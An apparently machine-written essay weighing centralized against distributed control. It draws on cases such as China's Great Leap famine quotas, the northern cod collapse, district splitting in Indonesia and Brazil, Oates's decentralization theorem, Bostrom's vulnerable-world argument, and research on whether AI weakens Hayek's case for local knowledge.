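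They argue that this happened because the state set quotas in advance, based on past harvests. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the figures behind the quotas were usually at least two years old. The state also took a larger share from productive regions, and it could not easily lower a quota when a harvest failed.

The economists illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20 percent. The government expects an average of 240 tons from region A and 163 from region B. It wants each of the three places to have 134 tons, so it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year.

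| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Left after a normal harvest | Left after a bad harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | 134 | 134 |

In a bad year, people starve in region A, which grows the most food, even though the two regions together have harvested 336 tons and the three places need only 300. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, and other causes for the rest.

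During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid growth, local officials competed to announce record harvests. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, report that all 22 provinces in their table exaggerated their 1958 output, from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong. Misled by these reports, China's leaders worried about having too much grain. They cut the area sown with it, and in 1959 they raised net exports to 4.16 million tons.

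Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain to find out who knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much to move out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own peasants. By 1959 the provinces were selling more back where the famine was worse, but Beijing's transfers did not favor the hardest-hit provinces until 1961. Beijing had no independent way to check what it heard, because it had closed the grain markets and controlled the press, and local officials staged the inspection tours.

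Researchers disagree about how directly these lies raised quotas. Meng and colleagues stress the role of old but verified figures in setting quotas, and point out that a fixed quota gives local officials less reason to lie. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) argues that quotas rose with reported output, so officials had to collect grain that existed only in their reports. Both could be true, since a quota can be slow to fall and still rise when officials exaggerate output.

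The reports were implausible enough to doubt without a survey. In September 1958 Guangdong claimed a rice yield of 60,437 jin per mu, or about 450 metric tons per hectare, which is dozens of times what a good modern field produces. Nobody in authority challenged such figures, which was an even worse sign than the figures themselves. In July 1959, before the fatal autumn collection, Defense Minister Peng Dehuai warned other leaders that famine was possible, but they did not act on his warning.

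Faster data processing could have shortened the delay in verifying harvests, and lower quotas would have saved lives. But a computer using Guangdong's figures would have recommended taking even more grain. Measuring the crops directly, as satellites and AI now can, might have avoided the need to rely on false reports, but leaders would still have refused to believe bad news.

### Setting one quota from one estimate

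Foreign fleets drove the total catch of northern cod off Canada to about 800,000 tons in 1968, and the stock then collapsed. In 1977 Canada took charge of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and cut the foreign catch, and the cod began to recover. The government aimed to let fishers take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, so the quota depended on an estimate of the stock's size.

Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), explain how their own department got that number wrong. The department had two sources, research surveys and the catch rates of commercial boats, and the surveys always gave a lower estimate of the stock. The scientists usually chose a figure about halfway between the two, since they had no good reason to give either source more weight. Catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985,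 but partly because the fleet had become better at catching fish.

The 1986 survey then found far more cod than the previous two. The scientists already suspected that cold water had made the earlier counts too low, so they gave weight to the high one. Their 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tons. Later work cut the assessment's estimate for 1986 by about 40 percent.

If one harbor had made this mistake about its own bay, other harbors might have exposed it. Here the estimate governed fishing from southern Labrador to the Grand Bank, where U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* describes several partly separate spawning groups. Leslie Harris's 1990 *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* concluded that the fishing rate since 1977 had been at least double the target.

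Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) describes how inshore fishers' catches fell year after year even though they fished harder, while the offshore fleet kept up good catches in a shrinking area farther south. That pattern suggests that the remaining fish had gathered where the trawlers could find them. Harris thought the inshore fishers' growing skepticism could have served as a warning if officials had been less committed to believing that their strategy was working. More generally, when a central estimate rests on two sources that keep disagreeing, averaging them hides a problem that somebody should investigate.

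Some of the missing evidence would have been cheap to collect. A scientist told a Canadian House of Commons committee that he could give the inshore catch rates in several bays for any year of the 1700s, but that nobody had collected them in the 1980s. He also testified that a laboratory director had suppressed a 1986 analysis showing that fishing was killing far more cod than officially estimated. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich similarly argue in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (1997) that nonscientific influences interfered with research in the fisheries department.

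Better statistics could have helped in the mid-1980s, but it is unclear how much. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* questions whether the data support the usual account of catch rates. Statistical assumptions also shaped the argument after the collapse. According to *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* (Myers and Cadigan, 1994), assessors blamed natural deaths after assuming that survey errors were independent across ages. A survey that misses a whole shoal can undercount several ages at once. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concluded that fishing was the cause.

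By early 1989, however, the department had a better method and more data, which implied a catch of 125,000 tons for that year. But the government set the quota at 235,000, so the failure was no longer one of calculation. On July 2, 1992, the fisheries minister banned cod fishing off northeastern Newfoundland and southern Labrador (Brubaker 2000, *Unnatural Disaster*). According to Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*, the ban put 30,000 people out of work.

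### Was authoritarian rule to blame?

A defender of central planning could object that these cases were chosen because they failed, and that dictators did the harm. The first objection is fair. Four failures cannot show how often central schemes fail, and Canada managed its cod fishery successfully in the first years. The cases can still help people recognize trouble in a proposed scheme.

Scott himself supports the point about dictators. He thought a full-scale disaster needed four things together: a state that simplifies society to manage it, excessive faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian government, and a public too weak to resist. He denied making a general case against planning, and *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) interprets his argument as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific. He also cut a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a development project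 in a democracy, to save space. His book is therefore a poor guide to how often planning fails where citizens can object.

China offers a better test because researchers can compare places under the same government. A study of about 1,400 counties by He and Wu found that where the 1957 purge had claimed more victims, officials later exaggerated output more and took more grain, and more people died. *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine* (Hu, Yao and You, 2023) found lower death rates in counties run by officials from the region, who collected grain more flexibly. Fear made the famine worse, while officials' ties to local people reduced the number of deaths.

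But authoritarian rule does not fully explain the famine. Meng and colleagues found that more people died in the more productive provinces, even though those provinces had, if anything, pursued the Great Leap less zealously. After the famine, the government was still authoritarian and set quotas in much the same way, but it took a much smaller share of the harvest, about 10 percent in 1965 compared with almost 30 percent in 1960. China had no further famine. Later harvests never fell as sharply as in 1959, so smaller quotas were probably not the only reason. Still, leaving a margin for error seems to have protected people even though the political system had not changed.

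Democracies can make similar mistakes. Japan replaced many of its forests with a single species of cedar after the Second World War, and Scott links the plantations to erosion, landslides and severe pollen allergies. In Canada, voters, a free press and angry fishers did not prevent the overestimate of the cod, but they did make it easier to expose. In February 1990, more than two years before the fishing ban, the government published the Harris panel's advice to immediately cut the share of the fish caught each year from about a third to about a quarter.

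## Deciding which tasks need a single center

Despite the collapse of the cod, dividing control is not always safer. Indonesia and Brazil both split local governments into smaller ones, and this damaged their forests and rivers. Because the splits happened at different times in different places, researchers could compare the same place before and after each split.

### Illegal logging in Indonesia

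Under President Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for 32 years, the forestry ministry in Jakarta controlled forest covering about three-quarters of the country. After he fell in 1998, much of the government's power passed to the districts, which began to split. The main forest islands had 189 districts in 2000 and 312 in 2008.

In *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics*, Burgess, Hansen and colleagues (2012) used satellite images to measure each province's yearly forest loss. An additional district raised a province's deforestation by about 4 percent immediately and about 8 percent after three years. In zones where all logging was illegal, the three-year increase was about 10 percent, so the districts were not just issuing more legal permits. The timing of district splits depended partly on paperwork and a national moratorium, and the researchers found no sign that deforestation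 had been speeding up beforehand.

Their explanation is competition between corrupt officials. A logging company needs the district's permission, and officials can charge a bribe for letting it cut more than the law allows. An official who controlled all the forest in a province would limit permits to keep timber prices, and therefore bribes, high. When several officials sell permits, together they sell more, because each bears only part of the loss from a lower price. In the simplest textbook version, one seller supplies half as much as would drive profits to zero, two together supply two-thirds, and nine supply nine-tenths. Consistent with this, timber prices fell by about 3 percent for each additional district.

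Weak law enforcement in new districts is unlikely to be the main cause, because the effect grew over time, when a new government should have been getting better at its job. The new part of a divided district was also no more likely to lose forest than the old part.

The study compares more districts with fewer, so it offers little evidence about whether the ministry would have done better. Suharto's ministry had given most of the timber concessions to a few conglomerates close to the regime. The result also depends on a company needing permission from only one district. Burgess and colleagues point out that more districts could mean less logging if companies had to bribe every district on the road to the sawmill. Whether an activity needs approval from just one center or from all of them therefore matters a great deal.

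### River pollution in Brazil

Brazil had 4,124 municipalities in 1988 and 5,507 in 1996, partly because federal subsidies rewarded places that split, according to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026). In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) studied how the splits affected river pollution, using almost 6,000 measurements from monitoring stations that stayed in place as the borders changed.

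Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 percent with every kilometer a river came closer to the point where it left the county, and by about 3 percent for each additional border between two stations. A typical split added one border and cut the distance to the next downstream border from 6 kilometers to 3. Together, these changes raised pollution by about 9 percent, which brought the average station close to the level at which water is no longer fit for swimming and other recreation.

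A mayor has less reason to worry about sewage that will soon flow past another county's voters. Satellite images show that lights grew faster along the last stretch of river before the border, which suggests that counties let people settle there without proper sewers. This effect is small, and two other checks are more convincing. Pollution from soil erosion, which a mayor can hardly steer toward the border, showed no such pattern, and neither did sewage in the years before a county split.

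American cities have a similar problem with air pollution. Hatfield and Kosec found in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* that metropolitan areas with more local governments have dirtier air, and estimated that the extra pollution lowers house prices by at least 3 percent. They used differences in natural terrain that had led some areas to form more governments than others, which makes the link less likely to be a coincidence.

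Brazil's Congress responded in 1996 by taking control of approving new municipalities, which almost stopped the splitting. The country also set up river basin committees, in which counties, the state and water users negotiate. These added a layer above the counties, as the farmers on Nepal's larger canals had done. Pollution rose by 2.1 percent for each kilometer closer to the border without a committee, but by only 0.3 percent with one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is weak because only 23 stations had a committee, but it is encouraging because the counties kept their independence.

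Some spillovers reach every country, so neighbors cannot settle them among themselves. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty limits the chemicals and restricts trade in them with non-members, but each government decides how to meet the limits. According to an essay on the economics website Econlib, the protocol is an example of useful global action, but action on such a scale can never be enough by itself. The protocol is also a success for polycentric power, since governments agreed on a common rule without creating a world government to impose it.

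### Oates's theorem

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates set out the standard way to think about this choice. He assumed that a central government provides the same amount of a service everywhere, while local governments respond to local wishes but ignore the effects on their neighbors. Under his decentralization theorem, if a service has no such effects and the center can't provide it more cheaply, local choice is at least as good as a uniform central choice, and better if districts want different amounts.

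Suppose two districts spray against mosquitoes. District A wants 2 rounds a year and district B wants 6. A district's loss is the square of the gap between the number of rounds it wants and the number it gets, so a gap of 2 rounds means a loss of 4. Mosquitoes fly across the border, so each round also benefits the other district by *s*.

If the districts decide for themselves, A sprays twice and B six times, and neither counts the benefit to the other. The best plan for the two together is for each to spray *s*/2 more rounds, since at that point a little more spraying would harm the district as much as it helped its neighbor. Each district falls short of that plan by *s*/2 rounds, so local choice loses 2 × (*s*/2)², or *s*²/2.

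A center that must treat the districts alike counts the benefit to neighbors but must choose the average, 4 + *s*/2 rounds in each. This is 2 rounds too many for A and 2 too few for B, so the uniform choice loses 4 + 4 = 8, however large the spillover. Local choice loses *s*²/2, so it is better when *s* is less than 4.

| Benefit to the neighbor from each round (*s*) | Best plan for A and B | Loss from local choice | Loss from uniform central choice |
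|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 and 9 | 18 | 8 |

The threshold for *s* depends on how much the districts differ. If they wanted 3 and 5 rounds, a uniform choice would lose only 2, so it would be better whenever *s* exceeded 2.

A government can also correct a spillover without taking over the decision. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe Oates's remedy, a matching grant that covers more of a service's local cost when its spillovers are larger. In the example, the center could collect a common tax and pay each district *s* for every round it sprays. With *s* at 2, A would choose 3 rounds and B 7, which is the best plan. The center needs to know how much each round helps the neighbors, but not how many rounds A or B wants. Even if it paid only half the right amount,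 the loss would fall from 2 to 0.5.

### A center that can treat each district differently

Oates's assumption of uniformity is hard to defend, since central governments build more roads in some places than in others. If a center knows what A and B want and how much they help each other, it can order 3 rounds for one and 7 for the other and lose nothing. In this model, which is the best case for centralized optimization, the center never does worse than local choice, because it could always order what the districts would have chosen, and it does better whenever there is any spillover.

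Central governments have often failed to tailor their policies to local needs. Agrawal and colleagues cite a reform in Bolivia that gave local governments larger grants and more control over investing them, after which investment matched local needs better. In Norway, local spending began to respond to local demand once the central government stopped dictating how to divide its grants. But AI could make a tailored central plan more realistic. A system that tracked mosquitoes street by street could give every neighborhood its own mosquito control schedule. If AI removes the need for uniform rules, the case for many centers has to rest on knowledge, incentives and the danger of abuse.

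Knowledge matters because the center may misjudge what people want. If it is wrong by one round in each district, it loses 2, the same as local choice loses when *s* is 2. The center does better only if its error is smaller than *s*/2. The weaker the spillover, the more accurate the center has to be, and with no spillover it can't beat local choice even if it is perfectly accurate. More accurate AI would therefore justify central control of some tasks with moderate spillovers, but never of tasks with no spillovers.

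A center may also know what people want and have no reason to provide it. In a 2003 model by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, each district elects a representative to a central legislature. In one version, which Agrawal and colleagues summarize, a representative picked at random decides for both districts. If there are no spillovers, she gives the other district nothing, because spraying there does her own voters no good. If spraying benefits both districts equally wherever it is done, she treats them equally. In another version the representatives cooperate, but voters then have a reason to elect somebody whose tastes differ from their own. In both versions, local choice is better when spillovers are weak and central choice when they are strong, much as Oates thought. An AI system would not change this by itself, because it could carry out an order to neglect a district as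 precisely as an order to help it.

The ability to tailor decisions also makes abuse easier. A government that sets the water supply separately for each village can cut off a village that voted against it. If it had to supply every village equally, it couldn't punish one without punishing them all. Uniform rules waste effort on people who don't need a service and give too little to those who do, but they make it hard to single anyone out.

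### Dangers that any one center can release

In the mosquito example, one district's mistake gives its neighbor a few bites. The comparison changes if a single mistake can harm everyone. Suppose several laboratories keep a virus that would spread around the world if it escaped, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of letting it escape in the next ten years. With *n* laboratories, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 percent for one laboratory, 9.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. To bring the total for a hundred laboratories back to 1 percent, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.01 percent.

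The calculation supports having fewer laboratories only if each new one adds its own risk. If ten laboratories split one laboratory's work and each has a tenth of its risk, the total stays at about 1 percent. A laboratory with no rivals or outside critics might also grow careless. If its risk rose to 10 percent, it would be slightly more dangerous than ten careful laboratories with a 1 percent risk each.

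It is usually safer for centers to make different mistakes, because when one fails, the others can carry on or help repair the damage. But if one mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, nobody may be left to benefit from the others' success. In that case, independence can increase the risk. Laboratories that use the same equipment and procedures tend to fail together or not at all, which makes it less likely that at least one of them fails. The same trade-off arises in the debate over whether the world should have one frontier AI project or several.

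Letting several groups each decide whether to act can cause harm even when all of them mean well. Suppose that five research groups each discover how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each group has an independent 5 percent chance of believing the opposite. If any group can publish on its own, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent with five groups and 64 percent with twenty. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The decision effectively belongs to whichever group is most optimistic about the benefits, and the more groups there are, the more likely that the most optimistic one is badly wrong.

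The groups can remedy this without a single decision-maker. If all five agree to publish only when at least three approve, the chance of a mistaken publication falls to about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent if one group decided alone. The groups must judge independently and keep to the agreement. A majority will sometimes hold back something useful, but that mistake, unlike a mistaken publication, can be reversed later.

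### Bostrom's case for a single center

A few billion people can't find one another and agree on a rule the way five research groups can. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns technologies that might give ordinary people the power to destroy cities. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

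His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to use one, but if one in a million did, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Banning the research would probably not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it or someone who opposed the ban would publish it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present situation, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation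 as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade.

The right response depends on where the danger comes from. If individuals can build a devastating weapon, governments need to be able to catch them before they act. If states have a strong reason to strike first, or if millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, the world needs some authority that can make states cooperate. The world might need both preventive policing and such an authority if one state refused to police its citizens. Neither would reliably help against an unforeseen accident, because a world government could also approve the experiment that caused it.

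*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls the most complete form of such an authority a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxes. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could leave most decisions to the people and groups within it, and it could end arms races that separate states may be unable to stop.

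The strength of this argument depends on how likely a black ball is, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to say whether stronger surveillance and global government would be good on balance. But he argues persuasively against waiting until the danger is obvious, because negotiating a treaty can take decades and the danger may not allow that long. Both sides in the Cold War understood the risk of nuclear war, and they still achieved only limited disarmament.

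### The danger in the center itself

A single center can also cause harm that nobody can undo, as Bostrom recognizes. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can see that other countries do better. A world ruled by one center would have no outside rivals, no refuge and no better-run country to copy, so a bad singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever.

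The surveillance Bostrom describes shows how much power this kind of protection could require. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send recordings to AI systems, which would alert officials to suspicious behavior. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, watching everyone would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income. But a system that can catch someone building a bomb can also catch someone organizing an opposition party, so a center with a narrow purpose may still hold almost unlimited power.

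In the laboratory example, replacing ten laboratories with one would cut the risk of an escape from 9.6 percent to 1 percent. But suppose the authority needed to close the other nine might turn into a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as an escape. Centralizing would then be safer only if the chance of tyranny were below about 9 percent. If there were a hundred laboratories at the start, the limit would be about 63 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a very powerful center is easier to justify against a danger that many people could release than against one that only a few could.

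Less drastic measures can often reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting every laboratory buy its own machine for making it. Officials would then have to watch a few suppliers rather than every biologist. Requiring three of five groups to approve a publication also reduces the risk without giving anyone general power over the rest.

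### Giving a center a narrow mandate

Bostrom points out that his hypothesis supports strong global governance only for problems that could devastate civilization. Most spillovers are much smaller and call for much weaker centers. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* recommends giving each service to the lowest level of government whose territory covers both its benefits and its costs. The European Union has a similar principle, subsidiarity, which leaves decisions with member states unless common action is necessary. But "necessary" is open to interpretation, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that the principle may not clearly settle who should do what. A river that several counties pollute can illustrate a more definite procedure.

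1. **Identify the spillover and measure it.** Here it is the sewage that crosses a county border, and a monitoring station at the border can measure it. Schools, parks and roads have nothing to do with it and stay with the counties.
2. **Let the counties try to settle it themselves.** They might form a basin committee, sign a contract or go to court. If this works, they don't need a new center.
3. **Change the price before taking over the decision.** A river authority could charge a county for the pollution it sends downstream, or pay part of the cost of treating it. The county would still decide where to build its sewage plant and whom to hire.
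4. **Reserve bans for harm that nobody can undo.** A river can usually recover from sewage, but the world may not recover from an escaped virus. Where a ban is justified, the center could have the power to stop an action immediately, but need the approval of several members to keep the ban in force after, say, thirty days.
5. **Limit the center's methods as well as its purpose.** The river authority may test the water at each border, but it may not search homes or withhold money for schools. If it has an AI system that can forecast pollution along the whole river, it can publish the forecasts without gaining the power to approve buildings or open sluice gates.
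6. **Set an end date.** The authority's powers should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps five years, unless the counties vote to renew them. The counties also need their own money and measurements, or they will have little to go on except what the authority tells them. Where the danger is catastrophic, a majority should be enough for renewal, so that one reluctant member can't end everyone's protection.

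The fifth step is hardest to follow when the danger could come from any household. A river authority can work at the borders, and regulators can watch a few DNA suppliers. But if people could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, watching a few suppliers would not help, and a center would have to monitor every home to stop every bomb. Before a dangerous technology becomes cheap enough for anyone to use, it is therefore worth finding and limiting any materials or equipment that only a few suppliers can provide.

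## Checking whether AI removes the advantage of local knowledge

One reason to let the counties along a polluted river choose their own sewage plants is that they know their own streets, soils and budgets. If an AI system could learn all that, a river authority could claim to know as much as the counties do. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner can know enough to plan for everyone else, and AI affects some parts of that argument much more than others.

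### The calculation debate

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not compare one use of resources with another. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without these prices, planners can't tell whether steel would do more good in a bridge or in tractors. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes this as trial and error, with the board raising a price when a good runs short and lowering it when a surplus builds up.

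*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. Hayek wrote that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if planners had all the facts, but the facts are scattered among many people. One person knows of an idle machine, another knows of spare stock that could fill a gap, and a shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers will sail half empty. Such facts change constantly, and statistics miss them by lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". Prices give that person enough information about the rest of the economy. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without knowing why.

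Hayek's case for decentralization combines three obstacles to central planning, and AI affects each differently. Knowledge can be dispersed among many people, though a phone call or a sensor can often transmit it to a central planner. It can also be tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. As Michael Polanyi wrote, "we can know more than we can tell". Finally, a planner that received every fact might still lack the processing power to work through them in time.

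Computers seemed likely to solve the processing problem long ago. Alex Chalmers's essay for the Cosmos Institute, *AI won’t fix central planning*, recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network for planning the Soviet economy in 1962, which the authorities rejected because of its cost. The essay argues that tacit knowledge is the harder problem. For example, a bank manager may sense from a borrower's posture and speech rhythm that something is wrong, yet be unable to list the cues.

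Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Cars now drive themselves even though nobody has managed to write that skill down, because machines can learn from examples. So we can no longer assume that a skill must stay with the person who has it just because it is tacit. Philosophers still disagree about what the machine has learned. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, while Collins and Thorne place an important part of it in communities. In practice, a planner needs to know whether the machine decides as well as the bank manager would.

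### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the most careful case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. They ask who should own the assets of a business, such as a café and its ovens. Ownership matters because no contract covers everything. A contract can require the café's manager to open at seven, but it can hardly specify how hard she must work to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. She will work harder at it if she expects to keep more of the proceeds, and her share depends on what she could do if talks with headquarters broke down. She could carry on alone if she owned the café, but she would leave with nothing if headquarters owned it.

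The simplest model has a headquarters and two managers, each with one café. The three first agree on who owns the cafés, then each decides how much effort to invest, and then they divide the proceeds. Each party gets the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the three could join the business, a rule known as the Shapley value. The managers can't team up without headquarters.

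The result depends mainly on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more an hour of effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, *a*, is the fraction of an hour's value that a manager could produce without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $60 when she and headquarters run her café together, and *a* is 0.2, so that alone she could make it worth $12. The three parties can join in six orders:

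- In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. If she owns her café, this contributes a sixth of $60, or $10, to her reward. If headquarters owns both cafés, it contributes $10 × λ, because headquarters brings the second café along.
- In three orders she joins before headquarters and has to work alone. This contributes half of $12, or $6, if she owns the café, and nothing if she doesn't.
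- In two orders she joins last, and her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés.

Without that last part, her hour earns her $16 if she owns the café and $10 × λ if headquarters does, so she invests more under central ownership if λ is above 1.6. For any value of *a*, the condition is λ > 1 + 3*a*. Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés, so if the condition holds, all three invest more and the business produces more.

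This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is only 1.3, the manager invests less under central ownership, but headquarters still invests more, and its extra effort may outweigh the reduction in hers. A λ below the threshold therefore doesn't show that local ownership is better.

### When knowledge can't move

The answer changes if a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighborhood and she can't pass that knowledge on. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, the second adds nothing when headquarters is working only with the first café's manager. Her hour then earns her $10 under central ownership, however large λ is, compared with $16 if she owns the café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is therefore better as long as she can achieve anything on her own, which is Hayek's conclusion stated in terms of ownership.

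Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes much of this knowledge transferable. AI can read records that nobody had time to search, learn from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn such things from sales data. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the first condition applies again. AI removes the obstacle that had ruled out central ownership, but whether central ownership is better again depends on λ and *a*.

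This resembles Oates's theorem, with the coordination gain in place of spillovers, except that the center no longer has to treat every place alike.

### How many cafés a headquarters can handle

Processing power enters the model when there are *N* managers and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

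The factor *N*/*K* appears because headquarters takes all *N* cafés away from their managers but gets the coordination gain on only *K* of them. With two managers and a headquarters that can handle both cafés, the formula reduces to 1 + 3*a*. With a hundred managers and *a* at 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as headquarters' capacity grows.

| Cafés that headquarters can handle (*K*) | Central ownership is better if λ exceeds |
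|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If there is room for ten cafés, coordination would have to make an hour of effort twelve times as valuable to meet the condition, but a gain of just over 20 percent is enough if there is room for all hundred. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership could be better even at a lower λ.

The drop from 12 to 1.2 probably exaggerates how abruptly control would shift. The formula compares central ownership of all the cafés with local ownership of all of them, but a headquarters that can handle ten could own ten and leave the other ninety locally owned. In their workshop slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) describe a more gradual process in which more knowledge moves to the center as *K* grows. The model also assumes that coordinating two cafés raises the value of effort by the same factor as coordinating a hundred,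 which they call a strong assumption.

The model measures surplus, the total value that the business produces. It leaves out the danger that headquarters sends the same bad forecast to all hundred cafés, or uses its ownership to punish a manager who complains. Customers of a café chain can go elsewhere, but an official who used these thresholds to decide who should control a country's grain would be ignoring the errors and abuses that made China's famine so deadly.

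### Evidence from shops and factories

Retailers began moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," co-founder Debbi Fields said. Starting in 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and its central managers decided what each store would stock.

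Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 percent today. Single-store firms' share of retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

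These figures fit the theory but can't isolate the effect of AI. Most of the change in retailing came earlier, with ordinary databases and satellite links. The spread of chains into new regions accounts for most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990, and investors were also buying and merging small firms. Market share is also a poor measure of who makes decisions, because a large chain can let its store managers choose their stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

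A study of American factories by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian comes closer because it measured decision rights directly. The study, described in the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-shaping the Factory Floor*, used census data on more than 25,000 plants. Plants that relied more on predictive analytics, software that forecasts from past data, left fewer decisions to local managers. Their headquarters also set more accurate targets and had more control over what data the plants collected. This matches the model's prediction, but it is only an association, and a headquarters that already wanted more control may have bought more software.

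Fernández Salguero tested planning in a simulated economy with 150 industries. The planner's average loss, a score that combines unmet needs, inequality and other failures, was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a market of independent firms. He then showed that his design favored the planner. The planner had data on how much each industry needed from every other, but the firms could not use this information. About 41 percent of industries in a typical run had no firm, and he had fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Because the planner started with much of the knowledge that Hayek thought it would lack, its lower loss is weak evidence that AI removes the advantage of local knowledge.

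### Flatter firms

More recent research looks at layers of management. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to map more than 3,100 American public companies, which had ten layers on average. They found that companies cut layers after adopting AI. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports a Korn Ferry survey in which about 41 percent of employees say their companies trimmed management last year. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) cites research by Kim and Koning, who found that start-ups built around AI were smaller and flatter than comparable firms.

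A firm can become flatter without becoming less centralized. If a company removes its regional managers, their decisions can go down to the shops or up to the chief executive, and studies that count management layers can't distinguish between these outcomes. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) similarly argues that access to expert knowledge gives workers more power only if the firm also gives them authority to act on it.

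Older information technology decentralized firms, while older communication technology centralized them, according to a 2014 study by Bloom and colleagues cited in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026). A likely reason is that workers who can look up an answer don't need to ask their boss, while easier communication makes it easier to ask. AI makes it easier both to look up answers and to communicate. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* provides some evidence for the decentralizing effect. After firms adopted software for organizing shared work, the share of managers fell by 3.2 percent, and the emphasis on working in decentralized settings in job advertisements rose by 5 to 7 percent.

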